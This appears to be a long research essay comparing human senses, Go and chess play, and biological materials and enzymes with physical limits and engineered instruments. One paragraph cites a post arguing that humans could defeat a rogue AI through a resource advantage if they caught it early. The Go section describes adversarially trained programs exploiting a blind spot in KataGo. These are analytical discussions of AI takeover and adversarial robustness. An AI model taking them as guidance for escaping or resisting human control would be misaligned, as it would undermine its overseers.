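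Three games are too few to determine the break-even handicap precisely, and Shin would probably have needed more than two stones if both sides had equal time. If each side makes about 120 moves, KataGo must gain an average of 0.15 points per move to make up 18 points. Shin therefore seems to lose about that much per move relative to KataGo when he has hours to think and KataGo has seconds. The old guess of a three-stone handicap against God could still be right, or too low, because nobody knows how many stones a perfect player could give KataGo.

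### How professionals improved after AlphaGo

Shin had studied with Go programs for years, as most professionals now do. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin et al., 2023) measured the effect on human play. The researchers used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the chance of winning after the human's choice with the chance after the program's choice. If the program's move led to a 55% chance and the human's to 52%, the human had given up three percentage points.

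The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and the quality of these new moves improved. Players may have copied some of them from programs, and a similar program used to grade the moves will naturally rate those highly. But KataGo's judgments also win games, so a player who learns from it should do better against it too.

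Professional Go players still had room to improve once they could see better play, even though generations of them had studied the game full time without improving much. That earlier plateau could easily have looked like the limit of human ability.

### Rating leads in different games

AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, had a Go rating of 5185, over 1,500 points above the best humans. In *Truth From Zero?*, Regan compares this lead with AlphaZero's in shogi and chess. The lead in shogi was similar, with AlphaZero approaching 4500 when the highest human rating he found was 2703. In chess, AlphaZero led by less than 700 points.

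AlphaZero's match against Stockfish illustrates how much of the difference comes from draws. Suppose each of the 72 draws had instead gone to whoever had the better position at the end, and that this was AlphaZero nine times out of ten (an invented figure). With the same moves, its score would rise from 64% to about 93%, and its lead from 100 rating points to about 440. Go works this way because the second player normally gets a bonus that includes half a point, so somebody always wins, and winning by half a point counts as much as winning by fifty.

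The large leads are also less certain than they look. A player rated 1,500 points lower should win about one game in 5,600, too few to measure the gap by having the two play each other. Researchers instead infer it from a chain of programs, each somewhat stronger than the last, so an error in any one comparison affects the final estimate. The shogi figure compares a program's rating in DeepMind's paper with a human's rating on a separate list, and the two scales may not match.

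Handicap games give a different impression from rating leads. In Go, two stones and extra time were enough to give the best human an even chance against a program that would beat him almost every time without a handicap. Small gains on each move add up to a reliable win, but not to a huge amount of territory. In chess, where the rating lead is smaller, Leela can start without a rook and still compete with international masters in slow games. These results show that rating leads alone aren't enough to rank the two games. They don't show that chess has more headroom than Go, because a rook can't be converted into Go stones.

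### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Even KataGo can play certain positions very badly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes how researchers trained opponents to find its weaknesses. These opponents won over 99% of games against KataGo when it chose moves without looking ahead, and more than 97% when it searched a little. They won by steering the game towards a kind of position in which KataGo misjudges whether a large group of its stones is safe, rather than by playing Go well in general.

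People can learn to do the same. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, studied the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo with no handicap and no computer help during play. Judged only by results against KataGo, he would rank far above the best professional in the world, who lost a game even with a two-stone handicap.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this type. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tom Tseng and colleagues, 2024) then tested several repairs, including repeated training against new attackers and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every repaired program, mostly by exploiting variations of the same weakness.

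A program can therefore be far better than all humans in normal games and still be highly exploitable, in the sense used earlier for poker. This affects estimates of how far humans are from perfect play, because these matches compare them with KataGo. Perfect play would never lose a won position to a trick, so KataGo is further from perfect than its record against professionals suggests. But we can't add this weakness directly to the professionals' shortfall, because the positions that expose it rarely arise unless a player aims for them.

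### Handicaps that no skill can overcome

A handicap stops measuring the gap in skill when it is so large that the weaker player has nothing difficult left to do. An engine with only a king will lose to anyone who has a king and queen and knows the standard checkmate. The engine can escape only through stalemate, which a player who has seen it a few times can avoid.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* argues that a large enough disadvantage in resources will always defeat any intelligence, and that people could therefore defeat a rogue AI if they caught it early. The post acknowledges that chess is very weak evidence of how large the disadvantage would have to be in a real conflict, where both sides can keep secrets, invent technology and win over each other's allies.

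Even within chess, how much queen odds help a human depends heavily on the program. In the post, an 1100-rated amateur easily beat Stockfish with them, but the Leela Chess Zero project reports that a human now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. Jaan Ehlvest, who was once fifth in the world and still had a grandmaster's rating at 63, lost three of four such games at three minutes each, though he thought he had moved too fast. The extra queen helps more in slower games. Kaufman, a 78-year-old grandmaster, says he generally loses to Leela at queen odds in blitz but generally wins when he has more time.

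## Human senses compared with physical limits and with instruments

Matches against engines give only a minimum for how far humans fall short of the best possible play, but for the senses we can often calculate the best possible performance. If we know the signal and the noise mixed into it, we can calculate the score of an ideal observer, a hypothetical decision-maker that makes the best possible use of all the information in the signal.

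### The ideal observer and efficiency

Suppose a faint patch appears on one of two noisy screens and a person has to say which. Each screen gives some evidence of a patch, and noise makes the amount vary from trial to trial. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average evidence with and without the patch, divided by the standard deviation of the evidence. A person with a d′ of 0 can only guess. A person with a d′ of 1.0 picks the right screen 76% of the time, and an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5 picks it 86% of the time.

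Researchers usually compare the two by their statistical efficiency:

efficiency = (human d′ / ideal d′)²

In this case it is (1.0/1.5)², or 44%. The ratio is squared because the ideal observer's d′ grows with the square root of the signal's energy. The ideal observer would match the person's score with 44% of the energy, which is a large difference in the signal needed, although their scores differ by only ten points.

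The result also depends on what information the ideal observer receives. An ideal observer that receives all the light reaching the eye will do better than one that receives only the signals leaving the retina. The vision scientist Wilson Geisler calculates ideal performance at successive stages of the visual system, and the drop from one stage to the next shows how much information that stage lost. This method can separate the limits of a sense organ from those of the decision made with its signal.

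### Seeing a few photons

Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne (1942) measured the faintest flash of blue-green light that people could see after sitting in the dark. Flashes that their observers saw 60% of the time delivered between 54 and 148 photons to the front of the eye. About 4% of the photons bounced off the cornea, and the eye absorbed half of the rest before they reached the retina. At least 80% of the remainder passed through the retina without being absorbed. The rods, the cells that detect dim light, therefore absorbed about 5 to 14 photons.

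The flash covered about 240 rods, according to *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, a history of the experiment and the work that followed. If seven photons land at random on 240 rods, the chance that no two hit the same one is over 90%. A rod must therefore respond to a single photon, the least light any detector can respond to. Researchers later confirmed that rods respond to single photons by recording from individual rods.

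The light itself also limits performance, because the number of photons varies from flash to flash. If the rods catch seven on average, they catch at least six in only about 70% of flashes. An observer who needs six to see a flash will miss the other 30% even without making a mistake. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, a recent study of depth perception, describes this as a less widely appreciated result of the 1942 experiment.

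Rods also send false signals in complete darkness. Heat occasionally sets off a molecule of rhodopsin, the pigment that absorbs photons. A single molecule does this about once in 500 years, but a rod holds around 100 million of them, so each rod sends a false signal about every three minutes. The eye adds up light over about a third of a second. In that time, 240 rods produce an average of 0.4 false signals, and the 8,800 rods under a later experimenter's larger target produce about 16. An observer who reported every signal would often report flashes that weren't there.

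The observers in 1942 reported only flashes they were sure of. When later experimenters asked people to rate their confidence, the ratings showed some sensitivity to flashes a third as strong. Part of the original threshold was therefore due to the observers' caution rather than the limits of their eyes.

It is harder to establish whether people can see a single photon. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) used a crystal that sometimes splits one photon into two. One went to the eye of a volunteer in a light-proof chamber and the other to a camera, whose images later showed which trials had sent just one photon to the eye. In each trial the volunteer heard two sounds, 0.8 seconds apart, and had to say which one came with the light.

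Three young men completed 30,767 trials, of which 2,420 qualified as single-photon trials. They were right in 51.6% of these, with a standard error of one percentage point. The researchers estimate that the photon produced a signal in the retina only about 6% of the time. Someone who noticed every such signal and otherwise guessed would be right 53% of the time (6% plus half of 94%). The result is compatible with near-perfect use of the signals and, barely, with pure guessing.

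Two other results support the claim that the volunteers detected something. The volunteers were right 60% of the time when they felt confident, and adding a second experiment with ordinary weak light lowered the probability of getting such results by chance from 5.5% to 1.4%. But no volunteer's results were statistically significant on their own, and *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* mentions another study with a single-photon source in which people detected hardly any single-photon signals.

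The retina may explain this. Its On pathway, which responds to increases in light, filters out nearly all single-photon signals along with much of the noise, while its Off pathway transmits these signals. *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* treats the existence of such a filter as a key unresolved question about human vision. If the brain relies on the On pathway, a person falls short of the physical limit that the rods reach. This might matter little, since an animal gains little from a signal it nearly always misses.

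### Hearing and thermal noise

The faintest audible tone carries about as much energy as the faintest visible flash. Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin (2025), in *How Exceptional Is the Ear?*, estimate that the tone delivers 5 × 10^−17 watts to the eardrum. If the ear adds up sound over 0.2 seconds, the total is 10^−17 joules, compared with 2 to 6 × 10^−17 joules for the faintest visible flashes measured in 1942. The tone moves the eardrum about a picometre, a hundredth of the diameter of a hydrogen atom.

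The natural limit here is heat. Hair cells in the inner ear convert movement into nerve signals by means of small bundles of projections, which the surrounding fluid constantly jostles. If a bundle behaves like a spring of stiffness κ, its typical thermal movement is

x = √(kT/κ),

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. With a stiffness of 10^−3 newtons per metre, x is about 2 nanometres. Researchers have measured 3 to 4 nanometres in bundles from bullfrogs and turtles. A sound at the threshold of hearing moves the membrane beneath the hair cells by only about 0.1 nanometres.

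From figures like these, the physicist William Bialek argued that the ear detects signals below the thermal noise. Bergevin and colleagues rate the claim as "unclear", partly because nobody has measured the thermal movement of these bundles in a living mammal. Even if the figures are right, the ear would not be exceeding a physical limit, because it can average over time and over some of its roughly 10,000 hair cells. Averaging 400 independent readings reduces the noise twentyfold, from 2 nanometres to 0.1.

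A tone at the threshold of hearing delivers about 2,000 times kT of energy to the eardrum, while a detector that caught all the energy in one vibrating part could in principle work with a few times kT. The ear may therefore be far from the best possible sound detector of its size, even if it is close to the best that hair bundles of this kind can do.

The ear also has a built-in amplifier, but it may not help detect the faintest sounds. *Physical Limits to Auditory Transduction of Hair-Cell Bundles* (Song, Lee and Ahn, 2015) describes an artificial sensor built to amplify movement the way hair bundles are thought to. Amplification strengthened the sensor's response but also raised the noise, so the smallest force it could detect stayed the same.

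### Patterns, letters and words

People use information less well when the task is to recognise a pattern. They come closest to the ideal when the pattern is simple and they know exactly what to look for and where. Arthur Burgess and colleagues reported in 1981 that people could be well over 50% efficient at discriminating such patterns against visual noise. People also do fairly well at some judgements about groups of objects, such as whether the circles in a set are larger on average than a test circle. *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics* puts the efficiency of human perceptual decisions at up to about 50%.

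On a plain background, even the best human performance falls far short of ideal, as Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, point out. They discuss two causes, noise inside the observer and poor use of the information on the screen. A simple model separates them:

efficiency = J × N / (N + M),

where J is the share of the information the observer uses, N is the noise on the screen and M is the observer's own noise, in the same units. Suppose J is 0.5 and M is 1. With screen noise of 1 the efficiency is 25%, and with screen noise of 9 it is 45%. Adding noise to the screen makes the observer's own noise matter less, so what remains of the shortfall comes from poor use of the information.

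Efficiency falls as patterns get more complicated. In experiments with letters from many alphabets, efficiency was inversely proportional to complexity, defined as the perimeter squared, divided by the inked area. A block-letter I five squares tall and one wide has a perimeter of 12 and an area of 5, which gives 28.8. An E of the same height, with arms two squares long, has a perimeter of 24 and an area of 11, which gives 52.4. People should therefore recognise the E about 55% as efficiently as the I.

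Practice makes little difference. After three thousand trials, newcomers to an alphabet identified its letters as well as fluent readers did, and efficiency didn't depend on age or years of reading. Performance levelled off far below what was possible, as it did for professional Go players before they could copy AlphaGo, but readers have not yet found a better method to copy.

The shortfall is even larger for words. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* (Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli, 2013) gives an efficiency of about 20% for detecting a short tone or a small striped pattern, but only 1% for identifying a spoken or printed word. In a room with steady noise, where speech gets weaker with the square of the distance, an ideal listener could follow a speaker from ten times as far away as a human can.

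People recognise words less efficiently than single letters because they identify a word by its parts, as Pelli, Farell and Moore found in *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition* (2003). In the formula that Dubois and colleagues use, efficiency is proportional to n^(k−1), where n is the number of parts and k is 1 for perfect combination and 0 for none. For the letters of a printed word, k is about 0.1. Efficiency for a five-letter word is therefore 5^(−0.9), or 23%, of that for a single letter, so the word must have over four times as much energy as the letter for a reader to recognise it, whereas an ideal observer would need no more for the word than for the letter.

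### The dispute over optimal perception

Many psychologists have nevertheless described perception as optimal or close to it. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people combine two sources of information, or cues, about one object. Suppose someone's judgements of a bar's width have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres by sight and 4 millimetres by touch. The best combined estimate gives sight 80% of the weight and touch 20%, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 millimetres. People combine cues in roughly this way. In the 23 papers that Dubois and colleagues surveyed, k averaged 0.89 when people perceived both cues as belonging to one object, and 0.37 when they didn't.

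But this sort of optimality takes the noise in each sense as given. A pair of callipers could measure the bar to within a tenth of a millimetre, nearly twenty times more precisely than someone who combines sight and touch perfectly.

*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) collects many results in which people fall short of even this weaker standard. Rahnev and Denison urged researchers to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and to build detailed models that explain behaviour across many tasks. The journal printed their review with 27 commentaries. One defended optimality as a consequence of evolution, since animals that perceive better are more likely to survive. Another, about navigation, objected that even the word "suboptimal" keeps the optimum as the standard and doesn't describe how people combine cues.

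The evolutionary argument is weak evidence about how much human senses could improve. Selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and a more accurate sense may use more energy than its benefits justify. Selection also had little to do with our ability to read printed words. The objection about navigation may be right about how to explain perception, but measuring how much better perception could be still requires comparing it with the optimum.

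Much of the loss happens after the sense organ has responded. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments in which people chose among several options, and found that most of the sensory information never reached the decision stage. For example, if the brain has evidence for six possible symbols but passes on only the strongest candidate, and that candidate is wrong, the person can only guess among the other five, even though the sensory evidence favoured one of them. This loss is hard to see when there are only two options, as in most earlier experiments.

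Efficiency also leaves out speed, and people turn sensory input into action far more slowly than their senses take it in.

### The eye and single-photon detectors

*Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* is only partly right to describe the eye as easily comparable to the best man-made light detectors. The best single-photon detectors use a very thin superconducting wire, cold enough to carry current without resistance. A photon that hits the wire briefly restores the resistance, which produces a voltage pulse.

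*Photon-number-resolving single-photon detector with a system detection efficiency of 98%* (2025) describes a detector that registers about 98% of photons, gives about 20 false signals (dark counts) per second, and can count up to 32 photons arriving together. *Modelling response time contrasts in superconducting nanowire single photon detectors* (2024) cites an earlier detector with a measured efficiency of 99.5%. The limit is 100%, so these detectors have almost no room to improve on this measure. The eye turns only about 6% to 10% of the photons that reach it into signals, mostly because the rest never hit a rhodopsin molecule.

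The eye produces fewer false signals than some single-photon detectors. *High-efficiency, high-count-rate 2D superconducting nanowire single-photon detector array* (2025) describes a camera of 64 pixels, each about 28 micrometres across, with 20 false signals, or dark counts, per second per pixel. A patch of retina the size of one pixel, at body temperature, gives about 0.6 per second, roughly a thirtieth as many. However, the camera detects infrared light with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, where heat radiation from the surroundings is a bigger problem than it is for visible light. Other detectors produce far fewer false signals than the camera. *Low-dimensional platforms for single photon detection* (2026), a review, cites a nanowire detector with a dark count rate measured in thousandths of a count per second.

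The human eye responds to single photons, but instruments far outperform it on other measures. The table compares the eye with single-photon detectors and a telescope ten metres wide.

| Measure | Eye | Instrument | Instrument's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of photons that produce a signal | 6–10% | 98% | 10 to 16 times |
| Longest wavelength | About 700 nm | 10,000 nm | 14 times |
| Width of the opening | 7 mm in the dark | 10 m | 2 million times the light |
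| Time spent adding up light | About 0.3 seconds | An hour or more | At least 12,000 times |
| Finest visible detail | About 1 arcminute | About 0.014 arcseconds | Over 4,000 times |

The wavelength in the table comes from a nanowire detector cited in *Unified Theory of Dark Count Rate and System Detection Efficiency* (2025). The figure for the telescope's finest detail is the theoretical limit, which the telescope can approach only if it corrects for atmospheric blurring.

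Telescopes outperform the eye mainly because they are larger and collect light for longer. In an hour, with a detector as good as the one in the table, the telescope would record over 200 billion times as many photons from a faint star as the eye does in one glance. Only a factor of about ten comes from detecting a larger share of the photons that arrive. An eye with perfect rods and clear optics would still see very few of the stars that the telescope can photograph.

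Size also explains the difference in resolution. Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, so two points blur together if the angle between them is less than about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of the opening. For a pupil 3 millimetres wide, the limit is about 0.8 arcminutes, and people with good eyesight can resolve about 1 arcminute. In daylight the eye is therefore close to the limit for an opening of its size. It falls short by a factor of a thousand only when compared with a much larger instrument.

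Cooling matters more for the detectors themselves. The nanowires work only within a few degrees of absolute zero, and every signal cable leading out of the refrigerator lets heat in. *High-efficiency, high-count-rate 2D superconducting nanowire single-photon detector array* treats this heat as the main obstacle to larger cameras. Its array has 64 pixels. The same area of retina could hold several thousand rods, and the eye needs no refrigeration.

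### LIGO and the quantum noise of light

The most extreme measurements of movement come from LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space. Each observatory splits a laser beam and sends the halves down two perpendicular arms four kilometres long. Mirrors return the light, and the brightness where the beams meet shows whether one arm has become longer relative to the other. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts of the Fourth* (Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues, 2026) defines the strain as this change in length divided by the arm's length.

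At its best frequencies, LIGO's noise is now equivalent to a strain of a few times 10^−23 over a band 100 hertz wide, which corresponds to a movement of about 10^−19 metres. An eardrum at the threshold of hearing moves roughly ten million times as far.

Quantum physics limits the measurement in two ways. Photons arrive at random, which makes the brightness flicker, and they also push the mirrors at random. More laser power reduces the noise from the flicker but increases the noise from the pushing. If the flicker contributes 4/P to the noise and the pushing contributes P, where P is the power in arbitrary units, the total is 5 at a power of 1, 4 at 2, and 5 again at 4. The standard quantum limit is the lowest total noise possible at any power.

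The best laser power depends on the frequency of the gravitational wave. *Transverse Mode Control in Quantum Enhanced Interferometers* (2023) reports that in LIGO's third observing run, quantum noise limited the more sensitive of the two detectors above about 20 hertz, and that the noise from light pushing on the mirrors mattered mainly below 40 hertz.

But as *Optical Spring Tracking for Enhancing Quantum-Limited Interferometers* (2024) notes, the standard quantum limit "is not a hard limit". It assumes that the flicker and the pushing are unrelated. LIGO gets past the limit with squeezed light, which has less uncertainty in one property and more in another. A separate 300-metre cavity adjusts the squeezing so that it reduces the flicker at high frequencies and the pushing at low ones. As with the records for touching spheres, a better method passed a limit that applied to an earlier one.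 Lost light then sets a new limit. If 10% of the squeezed light is lost, the noise power can't fall below about a tenth of its unsqueezed level, however strong the squeezing.

*GWTC-4.0* (2025), an introduction to LIGO's catalogue of detections, explains that the observatories roughly doubled their laser power before the fourth run and added this form of squeezing. A given strain moves the mirrors further apart in a longer arm, so with arms of four metres and the same precision in measuring movement, LIGO would be a thousand times less sensitive to strain. Its lead over the ear also depends on powerful lasers, heavy mirrors, a vacuum and elaborate protection from vibration. All this cost about a billion dollars, while an ear is small and works at body temperature across a trillionfold range of sound energy.

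Extra precision still lets LIGO detect more events. Astronomers summarise its sensitivity by the average distance at which it could detect two merging neutron stars. Glanzer and colleagues report that the median distance at the Louisiana observatory rose from 149 to 159 megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years) between the first and second parts of the fourth run, then fell to 147 in the third, when neither detector fully recovered from a break for repairs. Because the volume of space covered grows with the cube of the distance, the initial 7% increase should have brought about 21% more such mergers within range.

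## Biological materials and energy conversion compared with engineered ones

The bonds between a solid's atoms limit how strong it can be. Strength here means the pulling force per unit of cross-sectional area at which a material breaks, measured in gigapascals (GPa). Hanging 100 kilograms from a wire with a cross-section of one square millimetre puts the wire under roughly one gigapascal.

### Why solids break far below their limit

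We can estimate the limit from a solid's stiffness, the pull needed per unit of stretch. Glass has a stiffness of about 70 GPa, so stretching it by 1% takes 0.7 GPa. If the pull kept rising in proportion, stretching it by 10% would take 7 GPa. Around that point, neighbouring atoms are so far apart that their attraction stops rising and the bonds break. The theoretical strength of a solid is therefore roughly a tenth of its stiffness, though detailed calculations can differ from this by a factor of about two.

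Ordinary window glass breaks at less than 0.1 GPa. The engineer A. A. Griffith explained why in 1921. Stretched glass stores energy. When a crack grows, it releases some of that energy, but creating the new surfaces takes energy too. If the crack is deep enough, it releases more than it uses, so it runs right through the glass. This happens at a pull of about

strength = √(2Eγ / πa),

where E is the stiffness, γ is the energy needed to create a unit of surface, and a is the depth of the crack. For glass, γ is about 1 joule per square metre, so a crack one micrometre deep lowers the strength to 0.2 GPa. With a crack a hundredth as deep, the strength is ten times higher. Thin fibres have less room for deep cracks, and Griffith's fibres got stronger as he made them thinner. One about a millimetre thick broke at 0.17 GPa and one of 3.3 micrometres at 3.4 GPa, half the theoretical figure.

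Metals are weakened instead by dislocations, lines in their crystals along which the rows of atoms don't match up. A dislocation lets one layer of atoms slide over another a row at a time, much as pushing a wrinkle across a heavy carpet shifts the carpet. Pure iron therefore starts to deform at less than 0.1 GPa, although its theoretical strength is about 20 GPa. In 1956 an iron whisker, a tiny crystal with hardly any dislocations, held up to 13 GPa.

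Strength records from microscopic samples show how strong a material's bonds allow it to be. Builders can't count on the same strength in a cable, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a bad flaw.

### Silk, bone, steel and carbon

The measured values for silk, bone, steel and carbon fibre in the table come from a 1999 comparison of spider silk with other materials by John Gosline and colleagues. Each theoretical strength is a tenth of the material's stiffness. Toughness is the energy a cubic metre of the material absorbs before it breaks.

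| Material | Measured strength (GPa) | Theoretical strength (GPa) | Toughness (MJ/m³) | Density (g/cm³) | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider silk | 1.1 | No reliable figure | 160 | 1.3 | Thread a few micrometres thick |
| Bone | 0.16 | No reliable figure | 4 | 2.0 | Large enough to handle |
| High-tensile steel | 1.5 | 20 | 6 | 7.8 | Large enough to handle |
| Carbon fibre | 4 | 30 | 25 | 1.8 | Filament a few micrometres thick, made in long lengths |
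| Carbon nanotube | About 100 | 100 | About 5,000 | 2.2 | Microscopic, a single tube |

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder. Bei Peng and colleagues reported strengths of about 100 GPa in 2008, after pulling single tubes apart inside an electron microscope. The toughness in the table is calculated by assuming that such a tube stretches by 10% before it breaks, and the density is for the tube's wall alone. Fibres spun from huge numbers of tubes usually reach only a few gigapascals, because the tubes slide past one another before they break.

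The rule that a material's strength is at most a tenth of its stiffness doesn't work for silk. Silk has a stiffness of about 10 GPa, so it should break at 1 GPa at most, but it withstands slightly more. The rule assumes a regular solid in which pulling stretches all the bonds together. Pulling a silk thread first uncoils its tangled protein chains, which takes little force, and the thread resists much harder once they are straight. Bone is a composite of mineral and protein, so a single figure for its bonds wouldn't describe it well either.

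Silk is a little weaker than high-tensile steel of the same thickness. For the same weight, it is over four times stronger and absorbs about 160 times as much energy before breaking. It is also about nine times tougher than carbon fibre by weight. But evolved materials are far from the strongest possible. A single nanotube is about ninety times stronger than silk, although the strongest commercial carbon fibre, which people can use in bulk, is only seven times stronger, at about 8 GPa.

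These figures don't cover how the materials are made. Spiders spin silk from a watery protein solution at ambient temperature, and many eat old webs and reuse the protein. Bone repairs its own fractures and thickens where it carries more load. Manufacturers need temperatures well above 1,000 °C to make steel or carbon fibre, and neither heals when it cracks. However, steel keeps most of its strength at temperatures that would destroy silk.

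### Leaves and solar cells

Plants turn only a small share of sunlight into stored energy, even in theory. In 2008 Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort worked out where the rest goes. Of every 100 units of solar energy that reach a leaf, about 51 are at wavelengths it can't use. The leaf reflects or lets through another 5 and loses nearly 7 more because its chemistry can use only part of a blue photon's energy, which leaves 37.

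In most plants, including wheat and rice, making sugar from carbon dioxide loses about 25 of those 37. Another 6 go to photorespiration, which starts when the enzyme that normally captures carbon dioxide captures oxygen instead. The plant's own respiration takes about 2, which leaves 4.6. Maize and sugar cane first concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme, which uses extra energy but avoids most photorespiration, so their limit is about 6%. Over a whole growing season, the best crops measured reached 2.4% in the first group and 3.7% in the second, and most fields stay below 1%.

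A solar cell with a single light-absorbing material can convert at most about 34% of the energy in sunlight into electricity. William Shockley and Hans Queisser first calculated this kind of limit in 1961. Each material has a band gap, the minimum energy a photon needs to free an electron. Photons with less energy pass through, and any excess energy turns into heat. With a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts, for example, a photon of 2 electronvolts loses about a third of its energy as heat. A smaller gap would catch more photons but waste more of the energy in each one. Even with the best band gap, a cell loses some energy because any cell that absorbs light must also emit some.

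Silicon's band gap is slightly smaller than ideal, and other unavoidable losses lower its efficiency limit to about 29.4%. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi held the certified record for silicon at 27.8%, about 95% of that limit. The same year, LONGi passed the single-material limit with a certified 34.85% by adding a layer of perovskite on top of the silicon to absorb the more energetic photons. As with squeezed light in LIGO, the limit applied only to simpler designs. Cells with more layers have passed 47% under concentrated sunlight, and the theoretical limit for an unlimited number of layers is about 87%.

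An ordinary solar panel converts 20% or more of the light into electricity, at least twenty times the share that a typical field stores. But a field produces food or fuel that keeps for months, while electricity needs a battery or other storage. If a 22% panel's electricity is turned into chemical fuel at about 40% efficiency, the fuel still stores nearly 9% of the sunlight, above the limit for either kind of plant. Plants still have the advantage that they grow from seed, build their own collectors and replace damaged leaves. Their efficiency figures are also lower because they spend energy on staying alive, which a panel doesn't have to do.

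### Enzymes and the diffusion limit

Photosynthesis, like nearly everything in a cell, depends on enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme can't act on a molecule until the two meet, and in water they meet by drifting at random. This sets a maximum rate, called the diffusion limit.

Biochemists describe an enzyme's speed with two numbers. The turnover number, *k*cat, is how many molecules one enzyme converts per second when it has as many as it can handle. *K*M is the concentration of those molecules at which the enzyme works at half that speed. When the molecules are scarce, the rate is *k*cat/*K*M times their concentration, so *k*cat/*K*M measures how effectively the enzyme converts the molecules it encounters. The diffusion limit for this ratio is usually given as 10^8 to 10^9 per molar per second (molar is a unit of concentration).

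In 2011 Arren Bar-Even and colleagues collected published measurements for several thousand enzymes. The typical *k*cat/*K*M was about 10^5, a thousandth of the lower figure for the limit, 10^8, and the typical turnover number was about 10 per second. At a substrate concentration of 10 micromolar, an enzyme with the typical ratio converts about one molecule per second, while an enzyme at 10^8 would convert a thousand.

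The values range from about 10^2 to 10^9 in *Conserved interfaces mediate multiple protein–protein interactions in a prokaryotic metabolon* (2025), which uses these data to simulate a chain of reactions. The simulation treats the logarithms of the values as a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one enzyme in 44 would come within a factor of ten of a limit of 10^8. A few enzymes do reach the limit, and the standard example is triose phosphate isomerase, which helps break down sugar. According to *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* (2014), classic work on this enzyme encouraged a widespread belief that evolution has taken enzymes in general as far as they can go.

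According to the paper, enzymes fall short because greater speed often gave organisms too little advantage. Suppose one enzyme accounts for 2% of the time a cell takes to make a substance. Even if that enzyme became infinitely fast, the cell would make the substance only about 2% faster. A mutation that produced a smaller improvement would affect survival so little that it would probably disappear by chance. Bar-Even and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Enzymes in the central pathways that supply a cell with energy and building materials were on average about thirty times faster than those that make more specialised substances.

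An enzyme's best speed also depends on how much substrate is available. *Design Principles as a Guide for Constraint Based and Dynamic Modeling* (2015) notes that an enzyme with plenty of substrate benefits from a higher *k*cat, while one that is short of substrate benefits from a higher *k*cat/*K*M. An enzyme that scores poorly on one measure may therefore score well on the one that matters to the cell.

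Some enzymes are slow because the cell needs to control them. In the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, the enzyme chorismate mutase is slow on its own but speeds up when it joins a partner enzyme. The products of the pathway act on the partner, so the bacterium can slow production when it has enough. *Evolving the naturally compromised chorismate mutase from Mycobacterium tuberculosis to top performance* (2020) describes how repeated mutation and selection made the enzyme fast without the partner. The natural enzyme was therefore far from the limit of its own chemistry, but a bacterium with the faster version might lose some control over production.

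Many enzymes may still be evolving towards higher efficiency. *Harnessing Generative AI to Decode Enzyme Catalysis and Evolution for Enhanced Engineering* (2023) infers this from its finding that AI models trained on natural protein sequences tend to give higher probabilities to the sequences of faster enzymes. The paper calls these enzymes' distance from the diffusion limit an unresolved paradox.

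We can't assume that every enzyme could reach the diffusion limit, because that limit doesn't account for how hard the reaction itself is. Chemists improved one enzyme many thousandfold to make the diabetes drug sitagliptin, but *How far can you go?* (2026) reports that the final version still converted only about 25 molecules per second. The gap between an enzyme's speed and the diffusion limit is therefore an upper bound on its possible improvement, just as the gap between the eye and a perfect photon detector is for the eye.

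### A motor that wastes almost nothing

At least one molecular machine, ATP synthase, comes very close to a thermodynamic limit. It makes ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. A flow of protons turns a rotor, which forces the parts of ATP together. F1, the half that holds the ATP, also runs in reverse, splitting ATP to turn the rotor.

Each ATP molecule turns the rotor a third of a circle. In experiments on single motors, the rotor pushed with a torque of about 40 piconewton-nanometres, so the motor did about 84 piconewton-nanometres of work (40 × 2π/3) per ATP molecule. Splitting one ATP molecule under conditions like those in a cell releases roughly 80 to 95 piconewton-nanometres, depending on the concentrations. In 2011 Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues used a rotating electric field to push against the motor until it stalled, and found that the most work it could do per step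 nearly equalled the energy available from the ATP.

The F1 motor approaches the limit on efficiency only when it runs slowly against a load that almost stops it, and if it stalls, it delivers no power. Like any engine, it wastes more energy when it runs faster, so its nearly perfect efficiency doesn't rule out another molecular motor that could do the same work faster. The limit also applies to each energy conversion separately, so a cell can run this motor almost perfectly and still waste most of its energy elsewhere.

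Even within one cell, enzymes often differ widely in how close they come to their physical limits. A typical enzyme is a thousand times slower than diffusion would allow, while F1, which makes ATP, wastes only a few per cent of its energy. One possible reason is that every cell uses so much ATP that an inefficient F1 would waste a lot of energy.

### Christiano's comparisons of evolved and engineered devices

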